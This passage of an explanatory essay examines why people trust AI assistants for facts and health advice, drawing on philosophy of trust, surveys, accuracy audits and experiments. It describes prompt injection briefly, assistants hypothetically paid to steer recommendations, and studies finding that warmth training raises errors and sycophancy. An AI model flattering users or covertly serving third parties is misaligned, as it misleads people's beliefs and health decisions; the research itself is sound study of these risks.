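# Trust in AI assistants for facts and guidance, and how it can be exploited

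## What trusting an AI assistant means, and how that trust could be exploited

An AI assistant is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that answers questions and gives advice in ordinary language. The best-known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hundreds of millions of people now ask these systems questions they once asked a search engine, a pharmacist or a friend. Philosophers, computer scientists and security researchers have asked whether this trust could harm users, since someone might deliberately mislead them or training might unintentionally produce misleading answers.

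Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for his blood pressure hurts his back and asks an AI assistant which painkiller to buy. The assistant replies sympathetically and recommends paracetamol over ibuprofen, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, strain the kidneys. It also names a brand. The pharmacology is sound, but he can't tell from the conversation why the assistant named that brand. The name may simply appear often in writing about painkillers, the assistant may have consulted a web page that was really an advertisement, or the manufacturer may have paid for the recommendation.

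### How an answer comes about

Quite a few people have influenced that reply before the man reads it, starting with those who wrote the text the model learned from. A developer gathers a huge amount of writing (web pages, books, forum threads, computer code) and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. The model learns both drug interactions and folk remedies this way, because the training rewards likely continuations without separately checking whether they are true. Anyone able to put a lot of text online can try to influence what the model learns. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote of Russian attacks that already do this (*AI and Trust*, 2025).

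After this stage, a model can continue text but does not behave much like an assistant, so developers put it through post-training. They give it examples of good replies. Then people, or other models following written guidelines, compare different replies to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. This training produces much of the assistant's patience and good manners, along with anything else the raters happen to like, whether or not it helps the person asking.

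The company that runs the service then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user usually does not see. The company may use it to request short answers, caution about medicines, or a mention of its own pharmacy. It can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model. It may not have built the model itself, since many businesses rent one from a developer and add their own instructions. In *Can You Trust AI?*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) judge the secret rules that researchers uncovered behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot to be largely benign, but add that the rules could change at any time.

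For a question about products or news, the software often searches the web and copies passages from the results into the model's input, next to the question. It may also add notes saved from earlier conversations. The people who wrote those web pages then have some influence too, and a page can contain text written as a command to the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. Schneier says it works because the model cannot distinguish legitimate data from malicious commands.

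Last, the model produces the reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so a neighbour who asks the same question may get different wording and perhaps different advice. A billboard shows everybody the same claim, including competitors and regulators who can object to it, but they don't see the reply on the man's screen.

The developer has the most control over an AI assistant, and keeps that control after the user has formed habits. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) models what developers owe users on the duties of a fiduciary, someone like a trustee who must put another's interest first. It lists the system's behaviour, persona and memory, when it intervenes, and the settings that govern engagement as matters that stay at the developer's discretion. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, recounts that when the company behind the companion app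 Replika used this discretion to withdraw some features, some users felt they had lost their best friend.

### Relying and trusting

If the man buys paracetamol because of the reply, he relies on the assistant. Reliance means accepting or acting on an answer, whatever you feel about its source, as you might with a bus timetable. Trust adds the expectation that the source is competent and means well by you.

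The philosopher Annette Baier gave this distinction its best-known form in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there and count on new security guards to scare off poisoners. They are still relying on other people, but no longer trust them. Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on their good will, which leaves you vulnerable to harm if it runs out. Her first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, depended on him without trusting him in this sense. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

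Baier writes that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". This is more careful than the usual summary, roughly attributed to her by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that failed reliance disappoints and failed trust betrays. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* emphasizes being let down as a middle case between disappointment and betrayal. A stranger who tells you the wrong time only lets you down, but an author who promises a paper to a journal editor and then sends it to a rival journal may well have betrayed the editor, because the arrangement depended on loyalty.

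This seems to fit assistants well. If the assistant recommended ibuprofen by mistake, the man's case would resemble that of the stranger who gives the wrong time. If it did so because a manufacturer paid, while the company offered the assistant as his helper, the harm to his kidneys would be the same, but it would be more accurate to say that the company betrayed him.

Baier also analysed trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. The man leaves it to the assistant to decide which risks to mention, which products to name and in what order. He could hardly specify all that beforehand, and he is asking because he wants someone else to work it out. The same discretion lets another party work its own interests into the answer, possibly without a single false statement.

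*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whoever receives the trust. People can therefore trust someone who is untrustworthy, such as a con artist. Users should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the source is. The term comes from Lee and See, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies their model to language models. Overtrust is reliance beyond what the system's reliability warrants, and it often leads people to accept hallucinations, the facts that models invent. Undertrust is also a problem, because someone who dismisses every warning from a chatbot will dismiss a correct one about ibuprofen.

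It is harder to calibrate trust in an assistant's motives than trust in its skill. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the abilities its task requires, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Experience can correct competence trust to some extent because users sometimes discover wrong answers, as when a recommended restaurant turns out to be closed. But if a man with back pain takes a decent painkiller that the assistant was paid to recommend, his back gets better and his confidence grows, and nothing about the result reveals the payment. A long run of satisfactory answers is therefore fair evidence of competence but rather poor evidence about whose interest the answers serve.

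### Can anyone trust software?

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on software but cannot trust it. When a lift breaks down, for example, its passengers are disappointed but don't feel betrayed. *Keep Trusting* quotes Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, calling the guiding idea of "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense". In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) breaks trust into components and finds that AI can meet three of them: a user can have confidence in it, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. He argues that AI fails on motive and betrayal, because it can neither care that someone is counting on it, as trust based on good will requires, nor be a fit subject of blame, as trust based on obligation requires. On a third, "rational" account, trust is a prediction from past performance, which Ryan regards as only reliance.

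Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, before the current assistants appeared. But his argument does not obviously depend on narrowness, since a system could converse about everything and still lack feelings and responsibility. He also has a practical worry that calling the machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who make and use it.

The most useful reply, which Ryan himself allows, is that people can trust the company behind a technology. He says a bidder on eBay relies on the website and its algorithms but can trust eBay the company to deal with scams. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, a developer of assistants, call this trust in a derived sense, meaning that users trust the technology through those who designed and tested it. A company can make commitments and take the blame for breaking them. The man with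 the bad back may never think about the company, but on Baier's account trust can be unconscious.

*Caveat usor* (2023) agrees that some forms of trust require motives that current AI lacks, but it describes another form, an unquestioning attitude. To trust a person or an object in this sense is to stop asking whether they are performing their function. This kind of trust doesn't require the machine to have an inner life, and it is useful to someone trying to sell a product because the user has stopped checking.

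The objection looks right that software lacks good will, but that doesn't protect users. A person who counts on its good will is making a mistake that others can profit from. Schneier bases his warning on this risk. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which we have in a friend who carries a package across town, from social trust, which we have in a delivery firm whose staff we have never met. Laws and security technologies support social trust. He argues that corporations benefit when customers mistake a service for a friend, and that software that converses in natural language will make this mistake easier. He calls such services "double agents", which appear to work for the user while also working for their owners.

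He overstates the case in places. He writes that corporations are "precisely as immoral as they can get away with", but offers no evidence that this holds for every firm that makes an assistant. Baier's shopkeeper is a useful corrective, because a shopkeeper who wants profits may also want his customers unharmed, at least as long as the two wishes don't conflict. A company that sells subscriptions to satisfied users may be in that position much of the time. The worrying cases are those where the company's profits conflict with its users' welfare, because users can't see when that happens.

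### The argument in five premises

The worry is much older than current AI assistants. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that could play a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements back into questions. People confided in it even though it understood nothing, and Weizenbaum became a lifelong critic of the illusion of understanding he had created.

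Liesl Yearsley ran Cognea, a firm whose platform developers used to build conversational agents, from 2007 to 2014. She described the experience in a 2017 MIT Technology Review article, *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*. Users talked to the automated agents for longer than to human support staff doing the same job, she wrote, and volunteered details of their love lives and even passwords, whether the agent was a banker, a companion or a fitness coach. She also wrote that Cognea could double sales when it wanted users to buy more, and could increase their interaction from a few seconds to an hour or more a day when it wanted engagement. These are a founder's recollections, with no data or comparison groups, and founders tend to remember their products as powerful. Still, she was troubled by what she described, and the agents were far cruder than today's.

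Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, added the question of who benefits. Their May 2023 Gizmodo article, *Can We Build Trustworthy AI?*, asked readers to imagine a chatbot that suggests a holiday resort, and to consider whether it knew their preferences or the company was getting a kickback from the hotel chain. They made the argument more fully in *Can You Trust AI?*, published in The Conversation on July 20, 2023. They expected developers to largely fix hallucinations within a few years, so the article sets that problem aside and asks whether an assistant might be "secretly working for someone else", which it could do even if it got every fact right. The kickback was hypothetical, but they could point to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which claimed not to know whether Amazon was a monopoly but took little prompting to criticise the other technology giants.

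Put together, these concerns make an argument with five premises:

1. Many people rely on AI assistants for facts and guidance.
2. Friendliness and fluency raise that reliance without making the answers more accurate.
3. Users can seldom tell from the conversation that an answer is misleading.
4. Some parties want to push answers away from the truth or from the user's interest, and some training does so unasked.
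5. Such answers change what people believe and decide.

The conclusion is that others can exploit users' trust at scale unless safeguards prevent it.

"Misleading" here covers any answer that tends to leave the user with a false belief or a worse decision, whatever the cause. Deception is narrower because it requires the false belief to be an aim or a means to one. All five premises are matters of degree, and the argument is only as strong as the weakest. If users usually caught misleading answers, for example, little harm would follow even if the other premises held. It also matters whether the premises hold for the same people, since those who rely on assistants most could be the hardest to sway.

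The second premise is only that an assistant's friendliness is no evidence of its accuracy. A friendly assistant may still be highly accurate. The third premise covers only what the conversation reveals, so the man with the bad back can still ring a pharmacist. A changed system prompt can reach every user of a service on the same day, whereas a confidence trickster has to work on one victim at a time.

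The fourth premise combines two kinds of misleading output. Some is by design, meaning that a person or an organisation intends it, and an investigator would look for somebody with a motive and access to one of the stages where answers take shape. Some is emergent, meaning that training produces it although nobody intended it, and there may be no culprit. "Exploit" fits the first kind much better than the second. But emergent output can become more deliberate over time. Suppose a company discovers that its assistant flatters people, which nobody asked for, and that flattered customers stay longer. If the company then chooses not to fix this, the flattery has become something close to a policy. Yearsley thought the large companies had no bad intentions, but feared that the capital markets would push them towards influencing users' behaviour anyway.

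## What people ask AI assistants, and how accurate the answers are

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults about chatbots, its term for AI assistants. It found that 49% use them, compared with 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question somewhat in between (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About a quarter use them every day. The most common purpose is searching for information (42%), while 20% get medical advice and 13% get news. Emotional support (10%) and companionship (4%) are less common. Pew also found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads AI answers without using a chatbot.

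Pew asked about health in more detail in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to diagnose symptoms, 18% to ask about things they are uncomfortable discussing, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Medical use probably did not rise from 20% to 34% in four months, since the February survey asked only about "medical advice" and the June survey listed eight specific reasons.

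News is a smaller use. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main news source. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. The last use matters because it lets the assistant influence which other sources people believe.

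In the chapter's survey of 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the news stories behind it, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news. Dividing 4 by 9 suggests that roughly four in ten of those users click through regularly, give or take several points for rounding. These are self-reports and may overstate how often people click through, but the survey doesn't support the idea that hardly any users check the sources.

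Chat logs don't depend on users' memory. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, using software to sort the messages so that no human read them. About 49% of messages asked for guidance, advice or information, while 40% asked ChatGPT to carry out a task. By topic, practical guidance made up about 29% of use, and seeking information grew from 14% to 24% within a year. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports a total of roughly 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, which would mean about 1.2 billion requests for information or advice a day on one service. *How People Use ChatGPT* is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, and it comes from OpenAI and Harvard, so OpenAI was partly studying its own product. There is no obvious reason to doubt the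 rough proportions, though they are now more than a year old.

None of this quite measures reliance, because someone can ask for a workout plan and not follow it. The closest evidence in the surveys comes from Pew, where 47% of people who get health information from AI find it extremely or very helpful and another 48% find it somewhat helpful. This suggests that most of them got something they could use.

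### Distrust of AI and acceptance of answers

People say they distrust AI, so one might expect them to be cautious about an assistant's answers. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and only 16% expected a positive one. The survey also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

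Pew asked about AI as an industry and a force in society, and someone can think badly of the industry and still accept ChatGPT's answer about a rash. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group in the survey, with 48% expecting harm to society, yet younger adults are also the heaviest users. General attitudes do affect behaviour. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, but even among those who are more concerned, 21% do.

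Only 20% of respondents in the Reuters survey trust news from AI chatbots, but the figure is 44% among users and 17% among non-users. These numbers imply that users must make up only about a tenth of the sample, which fits the share who use chatbots for news. The users' figure is the relevant one for the first premise, because non-users' distrust doesn't protect anyone else.

People who distrust chatbots tend to avoid them, so the gap between 44% and 17% doesn't show that using chatbots makes people trust them. In the full report on Pew's February survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that most non-users gave possible inaccuracies as a reason for not using chatbots. The 44% figure also means that more than half of the people who get news from chatbots do not say they trust them, which looks like the bus-timetable kind of reliance.

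BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. That is well above the 20% in the Reuters survey, probably in part because "summaries of information" sounds more harmless than "news".

People who say they don't much trust AI may still accept a good part of what it tells them a few minutes later. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) combined three experiments in which 2,594 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a language model, which either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. Beforehand, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Those with more trust changed their minds more, by about two extra points of belief (out of 100) for each point of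 trust. But participants whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than those who discussed something unrelated.

The distrust people report in opinion polls is real, but it poorly predicts what they do with a particular answer. The first premise seems safe as a claim that people use assistants, and fairly safe as a claim that they rely on them, at least for everyday questions and health. It is weaker for news, where few people use assistants much and many of those who do also consult other sources.

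### How accurate the news answers are

The largest audit of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries collected answers to 30 questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included who the Pope is and why the US bombed Yemen. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, without knowing which assistant had written each one.

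Raters found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) presents this as the share of the time that assistants misrepresent the news. This overstates the finding, because the most common problem was sourcing (31%), and an answer could fail on sourcing by giving no source, even if everything in it was true. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems is a more relevant figure for users' beliefs, since the raters' instructions defined these problems as inaccuracies that "could materially mislead the reader". Some of the 14% of answers with seriously inadequate context should be counted too. Even an error rate near one in five is bad for someone trying to follow the news.

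The rate of significant problems also varied widely by assistant and by question. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Excluding sourcing, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing. In one of the worst cases, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical segment as Radio France's reporting, altered a quotation, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the material.

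The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

The percentages warrant some caution. The raters worked for news organisations that compete with assistants for readers, and they had no human-written answers mixed in for comparison. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. But broadcasters that normally block assistants from reading their pages lifted the blocks for the test, so everyday answers could be worse.

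The assistants tested are also old by now. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as its free default before the report came out, and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The assistants of late 2026 very likely do better, but an audit of 2025 models can't show how much better.

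### What happens when people ask for medical advice

Auditors usually test assistants with clear, complete questions, but real users mistype, leave things out and misunderstand the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in Nature Medicine, measured how much this difference matters.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden and very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would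 normally use at home, and most relied on internet search or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did equally well at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Information seems to have been lost at two points in the exchange between people and the models.

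| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the two columns comes largely from what participants typed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. If the man with the bad back in the first section had forgotten to mention his lisinopril, the assistant might have had no reason to warn him against ibuprofen. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

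The second loss came after the model had replied, when participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants finally listed. People evidently don't accept everything an assistant tells them, but these participants' choices were barely more accurate than the suggestions they received.

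The study's participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have taken less care than a frightened patient with a real headache would. All three models date from 2024, and a newer assistant that asked better questions could recover some of the missing information. But the researchers also found that neither exam-style medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. A newer model's higher exam score is therefore weak evidence that its users now choose better, and finding out would require repeating the experiment.

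In Pew's health survey, 95% of users called the information at least somewhat helpful. Many of them wanted a lab result explained or a quick answer, and an assistant may well be good at that. But people with a mild illness usually recover whatever advice they get, so the fact that they found an answer helpful is weak evidence that it was right.

### Assistants that correct false beliefs

Trusting AI assistants may still leave users better informed overall, despite a fair number of errors, if the assistants regularly talk people out of false beliefs. The best evidence for this comes from conversations about belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists have long considered very hard to change.

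In *Just the Facts*, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model restated the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. A model instructed to counter the belief then discussed it with them. The paper reports two new experiments with 2,193 American adults. Average confidence fell by 10.9 points in the first, which used GPT-4. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, it fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with 1.4 points for people who chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs. Of those who had started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it. This is a large effect for one conversation, but the average participant still thought the theory more likely true than false.

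The researchers then varied the conversation to find out what caused the change. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies. A single tailored message produced an estimated 79% of the effect. But when the researchers told the model to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, the fall in belief shrank to 3.8 points, even though the model still said that the theory was false. The experiments could detect only large differences, so they may have missed smaller contributions from other features. But the participants were not just deferring to a machine, since its opinion alone had only a small effect on them.

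It is encouraging that people responded to evidence, but they mostly had to trust that the evidence was genuine. In the first experiment, the model made about 13 specific factual claims per conversation, except in the condition without facts. Hardly anyone could verify that many claims, on subjects such as the melting point of steel or the Apollo flag, during a short chat.

The method also reduced belief in new conspiracy theories, which lack the decades of published rebuttals that old ones have. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Belief was about 7 points lower than among people who had discussed an irrelevant topic,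 and 5.6 and 6.5 points lower in the two studies than among people who had read a plain list of the known facts. In the Trump study, where little was known about the gunman, the model relied more on urging caution and asking questions.

The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less inclined to believe that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, though general conspiracy belief was about 3 points lower.

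In all of these experiments, researchers told the model which way to argue. The results show that a model can correct false beliefs when instructed to, but not that assistants often do so when an ordinary user brings up a conspiracy theory about the moon landing. In the version closest to everyday use, researchers told the model to inform rather than persuade. It worked about as well (11.6 points), which suggests that an assistant that just lays out the evidence would do some good. But that model was still told to supply counterarguments, and in other experiments researchers have told models to promote conspiracy theories instead.

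### Search, news media and friends

An assistant's error rate doesn't show whether it is better or worse than the sources people would otherwise use. In one direct comparison with search, Bean and colleagues found that people who used their normal methods, mainly internet search and what they already knew, did at least as well as those who used a model. The study covered only ten medical scenarios and used models from 2024, so the result may not hold for tax questions or current assistants. Comparing assistants with search is also getting harder because most Americans now read AI summaries when they search.

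The journalists in the news audit did not also mark newspaper articles, so the audit does not show how assistants compare with newspapers. The EBU and BBC concede that all media organisations occasionally make these kinds of errors, but argue that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. In the Reuters survey, 37% of all respondents trust most news most of the time, and 44% of chatbot users trust chatbot news. These figures do not show that people now prefer chatbots to the press, because the chatbot users are unusually keen on news and may trust newspapers more than average too. The assistant conversations about the Trump and Kirk shootings worked better than a plain fact sheet, which is some evidence that an assistant can do more than a short article to correct a false belief.

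None of these studies compares an assistant's answers with a friend's. A friend knows much less pharmacology but may know that you take blood pressure pills, the kind of detail that participants in the medical study left out. An assistant that saves notes from earlier conversations might also have that information.

As far as anyone knows, nobody had paid to have the models in these comparisons mislead users, or instructed them to. The results are therefore evidence of how competent the models are, not of whether they would mislead users under those conditions. Better accuracy would give people more reason to rely on assistants, and would also make a paid mention in an answer worth more to a manufacturer.

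## Why people believe a friendly and patient assistant

When people discussed conspiracy theories with a model, they were persuaded mostly by the evidence it offered, although they could check very little of it. Users who can't check a claim have to judge it by something else, and the assistant's manner is an obvious candidate. The second premise is that friendliness and fluency make people rely on an assistant more without making its answers more accurate. Experiments test this by changing how an assistant talks and measuring whether people believe it, or by training models to be friendlier and counting their mistakes.

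### Friendliness as a sign of good intent

According to the stereotype content model in social psychology, people judge others mainly on warmth, or whether someone means to help or harm them, and competence, or whether that person is able to. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) applies this to language models, defining a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. A model can therefore be warm in this sense without having any intentions.

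Between people, kindness is often reasonable evidence of good intentions. A neighbour's years of kindness probably tell you something about her intentions, because kindness takes effort and she will have to face you if her advice turns out badly. A company can make an assistant sound kind with very little effort. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) built a warm chatbot by telling GPT-4.1 in the system prompt that it was "a warm, friendly assistant" and that it used emojis and human-like language. A charity and a painkiller manufacturer could both write that prompt, so the tone is poor evidence of whose interests the assistant serves.

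People also believe an assistant because its answer fits their question. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Penn State, calls chatbot replies "hyper-specific to your particular question" (quoted in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The man with the bad back would have to work out which parts of a painkiller leaflet apply to him, but an assistant's reply mentions his lisinopril. This is useful, but it can make the answer seem better researched than it is, and a model can tailor a false answer just as easily.

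Patience probably matters too, since some people turn to chatbots with health questions they are uncomfortable discussing. Someone too embarrassed to ask a pharmacist the same question again can ask an assistant repeatedly, and may then never go back to the pharmacist. The evidence that patience itself raises trust is weaker than the evidence about conversational style, because experiments usually change the whole style rather than patience alone.

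Fluency also hides uncertainty. A person who is guessing often hesitates, but a model can write an invented fact as smoothly as a real one. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that the authoritative style of hallucinations may encourage people to trust them or give them little thought. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when they did badly. Several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable".

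Earlier research on warmth is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. In another, warmth made a chatbot seem less risky but did not make people more willing to accept it.

### A health assistant that gave false information

People also use a mental shortcut called the negative machine heuristic. They assume that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions, which gives them a reason to doubt a computer's advice. They may not feel that doubt when the computer chats like a person.

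In *Chat but Verify* (Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, 2026), Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 participants who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

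The researchers also divided participants among four versions of the assistant:

- One had no verification feature.
- One had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect.
- One had a verification button that participants had to click before they could continue.
- One had a verification button that they could click if they wished.

The more conversational style raised trust in the assistant, even though what it said was false. As the researchers had expected, their statistical analysis traced the increase to a weaker negative machine heuristic, meaning that people relied less on negative assumptions about machines. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button. When clicking was optional, nearly half of participants did so.

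People who choose to verify may be more suspicious to begin with, which could explain part of their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. The figure of nearly half may be too high for everyday use, since these participants knew they were testing a product and had a button in front of them. But they were asking prepared questions, and a cancer patient might check the claim about ginger more carefully, or might badly want it to be true.

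Since the assistant always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just makes every answer more believable. Yazan and colleagues varied both style and accuracy. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three of the six. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot.

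Half the study's design tested tone by comparing a neutral chatbot with a warm one. Both gave the same answers, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When the answer was wrong, people with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 times in 100, which is fairly weak evidence in a study that made many comparisons. People with the warm chatbot were also more likely to agree with correct answers, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which helps them when it is right.

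The warm chatbot's users did not score significantly worse when it was wrong, possibly because someone who rejects one wrong option can still choose another wrong one. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people consulted other sources. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot at 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a very friendly one, and may underestimate the effect of friendliness.

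These two experiments make the first half of the premise plausible, and Liao and Sundar's experiment is the stronger evidence. Sundar also told Penn State that participants in earlier research liked having a human conversation with ChatGPT, and that this increased their trust. But a conversational style includes more than warmth, and neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether the effect would wear off after repeated mistakes.

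### What happened when researchers made models warmer

A friendly manner could be harmless if it didn't affect the content of the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested this by training models to be warmer. They took the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning. The instructions asked for the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the Nature paper).

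The researchers then fine-tuned five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama) by continuing their training on the rewritten conversations. After two passes through the data, the models' replies scored much higher on an automatic measure of warmth, and human raters also found them warmer. Both the original and the warm version of each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions about common falsehoods, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

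The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. The average increase was 7.43 percentage points, while the original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%. Medical questions had the largest increase (8.6 points) and trivia the smallest (4.9). When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small invited the user to dive into "this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that many believe he did. When asked for the deadliest war the US did not take part in, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War and then mentioned that the US played a significant role in it.

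The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24 points, and anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Agreeing with such a belief is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

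The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase in warm models' error rates, 10 to 30 percentage points. The preprint's results for each model help explain the discrepancy. The table gives the increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points, averaged over the four sets of questions.

| Model | Question alone | User states a false belief | User is sad | User is sad and states a false belief |
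|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

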